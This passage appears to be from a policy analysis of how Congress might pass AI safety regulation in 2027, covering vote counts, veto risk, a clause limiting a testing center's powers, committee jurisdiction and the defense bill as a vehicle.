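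In 2027 House Democrats can pass a regulatory bill without a single Republican vote. Senate Democrats will need four Republicans, and Hawley has already sponsored compulsory testing. Finding three more would take work but seems possible, particularly if another incident occurs. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, because it requires two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

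The denial clause may still help in 2027, mainly in getting the president's signature. It might not help much even with that, because it covers only the center. Trump could sign a bill that denies the center regulatory power but veto one that gives that power to the NSA or the Commerce Department, since developers would face the same duties whichever agency enforced them.

The clause could even lose the bills a few votes on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Members with these views may see a center that can only test and advise as a way to avoid regulation. But most Democrats could probably accept such a center if the same bill or another one gave enforcement to a different body.

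Jurisdiction will remain a problem whichever party is in charge. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, which could handle testing and enforcement together. Some of the Democrats about to lead existing committees have lobbied against it to protect their authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. If they succeed, a bill that both codifies the center and regulates developers may still have to pass through several committees, and its sponsors may split it again.

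Congress could make AI rules harder to veto by putting them into the annual defense bill, which pays for much that the president wants. He could still veto the bill, as Trump did in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within ten days with the votes of many Republicans, but they were defending a bill that Congress had passed every year for six decades. A new AI regulator would first need enough Republican support to stay in the bill.
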